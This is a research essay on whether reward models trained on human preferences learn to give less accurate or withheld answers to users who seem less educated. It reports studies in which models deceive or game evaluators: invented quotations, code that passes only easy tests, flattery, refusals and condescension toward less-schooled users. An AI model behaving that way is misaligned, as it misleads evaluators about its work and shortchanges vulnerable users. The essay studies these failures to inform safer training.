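# Do reward models learn to condition answer quality on the user's apparent sophistication?

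## The question and the training process behind it

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train the underlying language models partly on human judgments about which answers are better. These judges can mistake a pleasing but wrong answer for a good one, and a question often reveals something about the person asking it. This raises the question of whether such training leads models to vary the accuracy of their answers with the user's apparent sophistication, meaning how educated or expert the user seems from what they say about themselves or how they write.

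Suppose two people ask a chatbot what color Greek and Roman statues were when they were new. Sharon Williams introduces herself as a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Jimmy writes that he comes from a small town in Texas and "didn't get much schoolin'". Ancient workshops painted their statues in bright colors, but many people picture them as white marble. The worry is that the chatbot gives Williams the true answer but tells Jimmy "white", because people like Jimmy would have rated "white" more highly. Williams and Jimmy are invented users from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions to see whether the answers changed. Ethan Perez and colleagues had raised this concern in 2022 under the name "sandbagging", a word researchers now mostly apply to deliberate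 failure on tests.

### How preference training works

Preference training trains a language model on judgments of which of several answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. They first fine-tuned it to respond to instructions, using about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors.

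Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. People whose judgments become training data in this way are called raters.

The team then used the comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number instead of text. It takes in the prompt and the answer together, so anything that users write about themselves is part of its input. The usual rule for fitting it is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that one answer beats another to the difference between their scores. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and r is the score:

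P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A one-point lead makes it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward model could add three points to every answer to a professor's question without changing the order of those answers. The worry applies only if the ranking changes with the user, so that "painted" outscores "white" when Williams asks and the reverse happens when Jimmy does.

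In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. The language model that writes the answers, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, produces answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

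Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far π's answer probabilities have drifted from π_ref's. The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that drifts far enough will find answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref.

Developers have since varied every part of this process. For example, direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. AI systems now do some of the rating, though Lambert describes the proportion as unknown for the latest models. Preference training is also now one stage among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),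 the company combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. A pleasing error can therefore score well on one signal and poorly on another, and the worry is most serious for questions where human approval is the main evidence of quality.

### Who rates and who asks

The rater is not always the person who wrote the prompt. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors rated the answers, while most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and acknowledged that a contractor reading only the prompt could get this wrong.

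For an early Anthropic assistant, by contrast, the user and the rater were the same person. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), a crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked the better one and continued the conversation from there.

This difference matters a great deal for the worry, because raters compare two answers to one prompt and never compare Jimmy's answer with Williams's. A contractor who believes that the statues were white, and who receives prompts from all kinds of people, will prefer "white" whoever asked. The reward model then learns the same error for every user, regardless of sophistication. But when people rate the answers to their own questions, each training example reflects both the rater's ignorance and the way the rater writes, and a reward model can connect them. Separate raters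 could produce a similar pattern only in some other way, such as by choosing the answer they think would suit Jimmy.

Anthropic's team conjectured that crowdworkers who wrote well would also judge answers well, so it selected them by the sophistication of their writing rather than the quality of their ratings. The worry about reward models depends on a similar conjecture. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The team also did not expect much fact-checking, and Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. But about 20 people supplied some 80% of the early data, and selecting for good writers narrowed the range of apparent sophistication from which a reward model could have learned.

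Ordinary users are a far more varied group, and some companies now train on their reactions directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta that predicts whether a user will put a heart on a reply. Its input includes up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, which gives it plenty of information about who is reacting. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly more flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Neither company reported whether the effect differed between more and less expert users. According to Lambert, paid professionals still produce the preference data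 for most of the leading models, and whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers remains an open question, partly because of the risk of flattery.

### Four behaviors that are easy to confuse

A model can respond to Jimmy differently from Williams in several ways, and they do not all count against it.

A model can use simpler words for the same content. Telling Jimmy that the statues "were painted in bright colors" and telling Williams about "polychromy" gives both of them the truth. Some designers want this. *ExPerT* (2026) and *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) both describe systems that estimate a user's expertise to fit the answer to it. Simplification fails when it drops something the user needs, such as a warning about a drug interaction, and the usual measures do not detect this. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured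 the complexity of answers by word length, sentence length and the share of unfamiliar vocabulary. They acknowledge that a lower score may reflect plainer style, less content or both.

Endorsing a misconception, however, can't be justified as good teaching. If Jimmy reads that the statues were white, he has been told something false by a model that can state the truth, and he is probably less able than Williams to notice the error.

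Withholding is harder to judge, because a refusal is reasonable when a model does not know the answer or when the answer is dangerous in anyone's hands. Neither reason applies to a textbook fact that the model gives to other people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat. With no user biography attached, the model correctly answered that nuclear bombs do. When the question came from "Alexei", a Russian villager with little schooling, it declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. The researchers counted refusals, wrong answers and condescension separately, which proved useful because a correct answer could still be condescending. One foreign user with little education was correctly told that the statues in question had been painted, but in a mocking imitation of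 broken English.

Finally, a model can defer to a view the user has stated, which is sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it for its analysis as agreement with a false belief that the prompt states or implies. Jimmy's plain question about the color of statues conveys no such belief, so the paper's measure would not count the answer "white" as sycophancy. It would if he had asked why the Greeks liked their statues white. A model that guesses Jimmy's unspoken opinion and agrees with it is doing something very similar. But deleting the user's opinion from the prompt would remove what prompts ordinary sycophancy, not an error triggered by Jimmy's biography. Deferring is a failure when the user is wrong about the facts, but not on matters of taste.

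In the following sections, "underperformance for less educated users" means less accurate or less complete answers to people who seem less educated. It includes both wrong answers and withheld answers, which may well have different causes. Raters who cannot spot a mistake might reward a misconception, but it is hard to see why they would reward a refusal. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized refusals even when refusing was right, because users seldom react well to them. The reply to Alexei therefore looks more like misdirected caution than an attempt to please.

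### What the claim requires

Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose that raters with less expertise probably favor answers that confirm what they already believe, and that training on their choices may then reward less accurate answers to less educated users. They offer this as one possible explanation of their results, alongside biases in the text from which models first learn, but their experiment does not test it. The proposed mechanism has five steps: raters make systematic errors, prompts reveal competence, the reward model learns how the errors relate to competence, the policy detects the same cues, and optimization exploits them.

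The errors need a pattern because random ones mostly cancel out. If raters who know the truth sometimes click the wrong button, the gap between the scores for "painted" and "white" shrinks, but "painted" stays ahead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time judges it correct, and what score a reward model trained on such judgments gives it. A systematic weakness in human judgment, such as a liking for confident rhetoric, carries over into the score. The worry also requires that less expert raters favor particular falsehoods more than expert raters do.

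A biography like Jimmy's reveals a lot about the user, but most people do not introduce themselves to a chatbot, and a question about statues alone could come from almost anyone. *Clarify User Expertise* examines whether language models can classify the writer of a single query into one of five levels, from novice to expert, with "unknown" as a sixth option. Because little public data records the true expertise of people who write queries, the test checks whether a model gives the same classification when it sees the same query again, so a model could pass by being consistently wrong.

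Even where raters' mistakes and users' cues go together in the data, the reward model may not learn the connection, or may learn only a harmless shift that moves all of a user's scores by the same amount. Learning that some users are easier to please does not improve the fit of a Bradley–Terry model, because the effect cancels out within each pair, but it does help a model that predicts thumbs-up on single replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from Meta, describes reward models of the latter kind that gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the quality of the latest reply. Those models were responding to the user, but that does not by itself make a reward model score a false answer above a true one.

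The policy also has to detect the cue when it writes. Fuentes and Mueller found a direction in the internal activity of three small open models that tracks how expert the user seems, and pushing the activity along it raised the reading level of the answers. They did not measure whether the answers became more or less true. Optimization then has to turn the reward model's preference into behavior. Shapira and colleagues say that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one, and that the effect nearly disappears when the original model almost never produces the bad answer.

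Each of these links can hold or fail independently. Raters might share a misconception that the reward model learns and applies to all users alike, or a policy might infer Jimmy's schooling accurately but use it only to choose shorter words. The behavior could also arise without raters. Some of the Claude replies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected read as though the model had adopted the user's voice. When asked about the amniotic egg, for example, it claimed to have a country education and a talent for whittling. A model that learned to continue text in the style in which it began might do that before anyone had rated its answers. Evidence that less educated users get worse answers therefore doesn't by itself show that preference training is the cause.

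## What raters can and cannot detect

Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out, so mistakes that favor a particular kind of bad answer affect training the most.

### Random and patterned mistakes

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much random slips cost. If raters who know the truth about the statues click the wrong button 20% of the time, "painted" wins 80% of its comparisons with "white", and the reward model puts it about 1.4 points ahead. If they slip 40% of the time, the lead falls to about 0.4 points. More generally, let p be the share of comparisons that the better answer would win without slips, and ε the slip rate. The share it actually wins, q, satisfies

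q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The better answer therefore keeps its lead as long as the slip rate ε stays below one half, but establishing that lead with the same confidence takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is about 3 times as many at a slip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

If 60 of every 100 raters sincerely believe the statues were white, "white" wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher. Collecting ten times as many judgments from the same population would make the estimate of that lead more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

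In an intermediate case, raters cannot tell which answer is true, so they choose based on other qualities, such as length, a confident tone or ease of reading. This does little harm as long as true and false answers have these qualities equally often. But a policy can change how its answers sound during training, and these raters cannot penalize a false answer that sounds good for being wrong.

Overall accuracy is rarely enough to determine whether raters were careless, shared a misconception or had different tastes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and any of these could have caused the disagreements. An error rate well above 50% on a two-way choice is more informative, because guessing alone would not produce it. Otherwise, one has to look at which answers raters got wrong.

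### Readers and programmers under time pressure

Wen and colleagues measured how well people detect a language model's wrong answers before and after the model undergoes RLHF, using two tasks with known solutions. The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Readers without a time limit had already established the right answers. For each question, the team kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test for the problem, an average of 34 tests.

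For the reading task, the team trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, against two reward models. The general one had learned from ChatbotArena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests. This substitute correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

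The evaluators were fairly capable. The 35 readers were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the team had dismissed ten others after a trial round. The ten programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

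| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

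Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming. These shares cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first reading experiment, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time because the arguments misled them. An error rate above 50% is hard to explain by noise.

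Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators became less accurate, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible individuals don't explain the decline. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

Their comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the model often invented evidence that had little to do with its answer, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, it invented quotations and statistics that supported its answer, and it argued for one option throughout. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. One evaluator was completely sure that a program was correct, and it passed all four tests the evaluator had written, but it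 passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. This time the answers became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The arguments in the reading task were rather unconvincing, since training had not rewarded the model for improving them. This suggests that the other versions learned to persuade because their reward was imperfect, not because of reinforcement learning as such.

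The results concern what capable people miss when they are short of time. The team did not compare evaluators of different ability, which it lists as a limitation, so the experiment does not show whether less expert people are easier to mislead or whether different errors mislead them.

### What a re-examination changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) originally meant to build on this experiment. When they ran its code, they found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

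They traced this to missing text. The policy received only the beginning of each story, fewer than 500 tokens of several thousand. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked the information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When the policy cannot find the answer and the reward model cannot check it, training can improve little except the policy's persuasiveness.

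Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too, so the model was no longer gaining reward while its accuracy fell.

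It is not entirely clear which correction did this. When the team took the full story away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the story mattered for learning the task. But accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose, so the new model or the request to reason first must have contributed something. The team did not test those two changes separately.

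They also did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and only human evaluators could show whether it had. They did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which had the same problem, or the training on programming, where they found a milder version of it. The programming setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may also have encouraged dense and unreadable code.

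The original team replied that it had restricted the information by design, because people short of time cannot check a long article either. It added that developers with little computing power often shorten texts in training, and it stood by its description of the deception as unintended. The first defense is only partly convincing, because the human evaluators had three minutes to search the passage, while the reward models never received it. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, which do not include the passage, but the paper does not discuss the consequences of leaving it out.

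Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions and is a plausible risk for future models. But they object that the experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training on paid raters' judgments, and that its reported size is probably inflated.

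This criticism doesn't affect the measurements of the human evaluators, which hold however the models came to write such arguments. Readers with the passage in front of them accepted 65–70% of the models' wrong answers after RLHF and more than 40% before it. But the reading experiments no longer support the claim that normal training produces arguments of this kind, and the programming result is still unsettled.

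### When experts and non-experts judge the same answers

If people this capable miss so much, we next need to know whether less expert raters make different mistakes or only more of them. Finding out requires both groups to judge the same answers.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when answers sounded confident. The researchers used hidden instructions to make five language models write either authoritatively or cautiously about products, news stories and how-to questions. Crowdworkers, who were told to consult Wikipedia or Google, then marked the factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves as the expert standard. Crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers reported them in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were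 7.1% and 12.5%.

The crowdworkers therefore missed errors in both styles, and they also rated the cautious answers as less accurate when the researchers found them more accurate. Their mistakes systematically favored confident falsehoods. However, the researchers' own ranking is uncertain because the sample had only about 60 answers in each style, and they knew what result they were hoping to find. They may also have done better because they were more patient, not because they knew more. Most of the facts were easy to look up, so an expert in a hurry might make the same mistake as the crowdworkers.

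Another pair of instructions in the experiment made the models write either in technical language or as if to a child. The researchers found factual errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the technical ones, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The crowdworkers found errors in only 5.1% and 4.4%, respectively. If simplification does introduce errors, raters like these would not have penalized them.

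Hosking and colleagues also found that when people gave an answer a single overall grade, refusing a reasonable request lowered the grade most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Confident answers tended to get better grades (a correlation of 0.68). Even judgments about facts depended partly on the general impression. Crowdworkers rated an answer as less factual when the researchers paired it with the wrong question, though its statements were just as true.

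The gap in knowledge between experts and laypeople is wider in medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took patients' questions from an online health service and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them. Four physicians graded the AI's answers for accuracy. Laypeople then judged accurate AI answers, less accurate AI answers and doctors' answers without knowing which was which. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors'.

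The laypeople were more favorable to the AI's accurate answers than to its less accurate ones, but only by eight points, and they rated the less accurate ones at least as well as the doctors' answers. They may have found the AI's answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate. They seem to have been weak at detecting inaccuracy and to have liked clarity. They did not prefer false answers to true ones, and they never had to choose between two answers to the same question.

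The expert grades are also less reliable because the physicians who gave them knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to grade answers from AI and from doctors without telling them the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the answers that laypeople seemed to overrate may therefore have deserved higher grades from the experts.

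The problem persists with newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 30 medical questions from an internet forum and collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Five physicians rated the 90 answers for accuracy, completeness, possible harm and similar qualities. Their ratings differed clearly between the models, and ChatGPT did best on most measures. Ten laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the same answers were, and gave all three models about equally good marks. *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* reports a similar result on a very small scale. Specialists rated the chatbot's accuracy 4.1 out of 5, while ten laypeople, several of whom had not gone beyond middle school, found every answer trustworthy.

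Most of this is insensitivity, and the physicians and laypeople in Afolabi and colleagues' study were not rating quite the same thing. But among ChatGPT's answers, laypeople found the ones that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand. Raters who reward ease of reading would then favor the less accurate answer, even with no opinion about the medicine. Gemini's answers showed no such conflict, and laypeople trusted the more accurate ones more.

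In other cases a lack of expertise makes little difference to the choice. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared advice on medication from physicians and from ChatGPT. They preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of 70 cases respectively, but they disagreed about the facts. The beginner reported factual errors in 45.7% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. People can evidently choose the better answer without identifying what is wrong with the other one. A reward model trained on these choices would have learned much the same thing from all three evaluators, because the choices record only which answer won. This is reassuring for pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality, but it tells us less about pairs in which the false answer is as polished as the true one.

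### Preferences that differ with education

The worry about Jimmy and Williams requires that people with less education prefer a particular false answer that people with more education reject. None of these comparisons shows this, but a study from India comes much closer. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) chose three complaints that Indian doctors often treat against official guidelines. These doctors give antibiotics for a common cold, antidiarrheal drugs to a small child with a stomach virus, and injections for tension headaches. For each complaint, physicians helped write two chatbot conversations that reached the same correct diagnosis, but one ended with the treatment in the guidelines and the other with the popular one.

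The researchers showed these pairs to 100 people who worked at a large campus in Bangalore, from researchers to kitchen staff, and asked whose advice they would accept. Half had at least a bachelor's degree and half had no schooling beyond grade 12. Among the graduates, 64% chose the correct advice for at least two of the three complaints, compared with 28% of the less educated group. Both figures differ significantly from chance. By majority, the two groups ranked the same two chatbots in opposite orders.

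Their explanations show why more careful reading would not have fixed this. Many participants expected a consultation to end with a prescription and took advice to rest as a refusal to help. One said, "Action is better than doing nothing." Others relied on what their own doctors did, or thought the chatbot recommending the popular drugs sounded more like a real physician. Only two of the 100 participants mentioned that antibiotics do not work against viruses. The mistake came from experience with a health system where doctors prescribe these treatments.

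The study has several limits as evidence about preference training. Participants said which advice they would follow, and a paid rater who has to judge accuracy might choose differently. Education on this campus also correlated with income, occupation and experience of health care, so schooling itself may not be the cause. The researchers chose the three complaints because popular opinion about them contradicts the guidelines, which is not true of most questions people ask chatbots. More than a third of the graduates also preferred the wrong advice.

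The preference was also easy to change. Raghunath and colleagues tested another 100 people, this time adding a sentence or two of explanation to the correct advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections rather than colds. Now 85% preferred the correct advice, and support for it rose in both groups, although graduates still chose it more often. In training, less educated raters may prefer a familiar error to a bare correct answer, but they can prefer a correct answer that addresses the familiar belief, so a policy would not have to say false things to please them.

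### How to tell who is an expert

Research of this kind depends on sorting people by competence, and the usual labels are unreliable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not and 80.8% for local students with training in the subject. The paper attributes the crowdworkers' results to the recruitment platform's question about "English language" expertise, which did not make clear that this meant linguistics.

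The difference between experts and crowdworkers may also sometimes reflect attention more than knowledge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares ratings of the same supportive conversations by experts, crowdworkers and language models. In examples where the crowdworkers' ratings differed from those of the other two groups, the experts never disagreed about whether a reply was dismissive or validating. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers missed nuances or paid too little attention to context. This looks more like noise than a shared preference for bad replies, though a few examples are not enough to establish that.

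The pronoun result matters for reward models because a prompt contains what users say about themselves, not how well they would do on a test. If claiming expertise predicts accuracy as poorly as it did among those crowdworkers, conditioning on the claim would not help a reward model. In the Bangalore study, however, years of schooling predicted the choice quite well, and schooling is the kind of thing Jimmy's introduction reveals.

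## How raters' competence can enter a reward model

A reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, not the rater's education. So differences between raters can make its scores depend on the user only if something in the prompt helps predict who rated the answers or changes how raters judge them.

### Experts and novices in one dataset

Divide the raters into types, such as experts and novices, and write k for the type. For a prompt x, the share of comparisons that answer a wins against answer b is then a weighted average:

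P(a beats b | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · P(a beats b | x, k)

P(k | x) is the share of type-k raters among the people who rate prompts like x, and the other factor is how often raters of that type prefer a. Training fits the reward model to the average on the left. If experts and novices write differently and rate their own prompts, P(k | x) changes with the style of the prompt, and the answer that raters prefer on average may change too.

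In the statue example, suppose that experts prefer "painted" to "white" 90% of the time and novices do so 30% of the time (these numbers are invented). Experts supply 80% of the ratings on prompts written in Williams's style and 20% on prompts written in Jimmy's, and novices supply the rest. "Painted" then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the comparisons on Williams-style prompts and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% on Jimmy-style prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a winning share p into a score margin of ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives +1.27 for Williams and −0.32 for Jimmy. The reward model therefore scores the true answer above the misconception for Williams and below it for Jimmy, although no rater meant to treat them differently.

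| Who rates, and how often novices prefer the truth | Williams's style: true answer wins (margin) | Jimmy's style: true answer wins (margin) |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly rate prompts in their own style; 30% | 78% (+1.27) | 42% (−0.32) |
| Random assignment, half experts and half novices; 30% | 60% (+0.41) | 60% (+0.41) |
| People mostly rate prompts in their own style; 55% | 83% (+1.59) | 62% (+0.49) |

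Random assignment makes the margins equal because the style of a prompt no longer predicts who rates it. If novices prefer the true answer 55% of the time, the margin is smaller for Jimmy but still positive. More generally, if experts choose the true answer with probability e and novices with a lower probability n, the ranking reverses when experts give less than (½ − n) / (e − n) of the ratings, which is one third in the example. Sorting raters can therefore reverse the ranking only if n is below one half, meaning that novices are wrong about the particular question more often than they are right.

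Assigning raters at random would keep the reward model from treating the two groups of users differently, but it could still favor wrong answers. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that graduates preferred a correct answer in 64% of comparisons and less educated raters in 28%. These are the shares of each group that mostly chose the correct advice in Bangalore. An even mix of raters would then prefer the correct answer only 46% of the time, and the reward model would favor the wrong advice for everyone. With the 80/20 sorting of the example, the correct advice would win 57% of the time on graduates' prompts and 35% on the others, so random assignment would give graduates worse answers.

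The pressure to learn such a pattern depends heavily on how well writing style predicts the rater. In the statue example, taking style into account lowers the average training loss from 0.673 to 0.604, or about 10%. If experts supplied 60% of the ratings in Williams's style and 40% in Jimmy's, the reduction would be only about 1%, and the model would score "painted" higher in both styles. Taking style into account lowers the loss only on questions where the two groups disagree.

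Real datasets seldom contain the same question from many people, so a reward model cannot simply count votes about statues. It has to generalize from features of prompts and answers, and it may rely on the wrong ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how well reward models separate features that usually occur together. They trained reward models on answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and varied how closely the two scores were correlated. On test answers where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% as the correlation in training rose from 0 to 0.9. A reward model could confuse features in Jimmy's case too. It might learn that people who write like him prefer short, confident answers, and then favor "white" because it is short and confident, without having learned anything about popular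 misconceptions.

### Hidden context

The mixture formula is part of a more general theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, lapses of judgment, and the criterion the rater had in mind. The worry about Jimmy involves context that is only partly hidden, because his prompt reveals some of it.

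They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, which real training only approximates.

With more than two answers, this rule can favor a falsehood that most raters reject. Suppose 60% of raters are experts who rank "painted" first, "white" second and "black" last. The other 40% are novices, who find paint the least believable and rank "white" first, "black" second and "painted" last. "Painted" wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. "White" wins only 40% against "painted" but 100% against "black", an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score. Experts would have to supply more than two thirds of the ratings to put "painted" on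 top, whereas a bare majority would be enough if "painted" and "white" were the only answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer trains it on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer to read about things other than Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts low-income students.

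The harm here arises because the reward model has no information about who is asking. If low-income students revealed their circumstances in their prompts and rated their own answers, the mixture formula could bring grants back into the answers they receive. The same mechanism that might give Jimmy a misconception would then give these students what they need. In the theory, a novice's mistake and a poor student's different needs are both values of the hidden variable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone are not generally enough to determine which answer has the highest average value to users. Withholding all information about the user from a reward model would therefore do some harm wherever users' needs really differ.

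They propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested this on Anthropic's public comparison data, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One version of their method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the text when trained on the helpfulness data alone, and 77% when trained on the harmlessness data alone. When they combined the two sets without labeling which was which, the figure fell to 53%.

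A developer could tell from a low figure that raters disagree for reasons outside the text, but not whether those reasons include expertise. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that this method averages over the hidden variable separately for each answer, and so ignores that one person gives many ratings. Studying competence requires data that link ratings to the people who gave them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides these links and a detailed profile of each of its 1,500 participants, but it focuses more on controversial and value-laden topics than on factual errors.

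### Which ways of collecting data meet the conditions

A reversal like the one in the statue example requires that novices favor a particular falsehood, that prompts reveal something about the rater, and that people tend to rate prompts like their own. Whether the last condition holds depends on how a company collects its data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyze what happens when people rate replies to prompts they wrote themselves. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon and like the detail, while untrained users do none of these things. Expertise is then a confounder because it affects both the question and the choice of reply. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this confounding, although raters may still disagree.

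They also simulated the problem using partly synthetic ratings, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the raters' two goals. They told the reward models each rater's goal and varied how often the type of prompt matched it. When every training prompt matched its rater's goal, all three kinds of reward model they tried got just under 55% of the choices right in cases where prompt and goal did not match. Accuracy improved as the training prompts matched the goals less consistently. The experiment did not involve expertise, but the same problem applies to it. If only novices rate prompts like Jimmy's, the data contain no evidence of which answer to him an expert would prefer.

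Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages, but they were a small group selected for good writing. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company also told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest replies. That discourages raters from knowingly rewarding a pleasing falsehood, but it doesn't stop them from rewarding one they believe.

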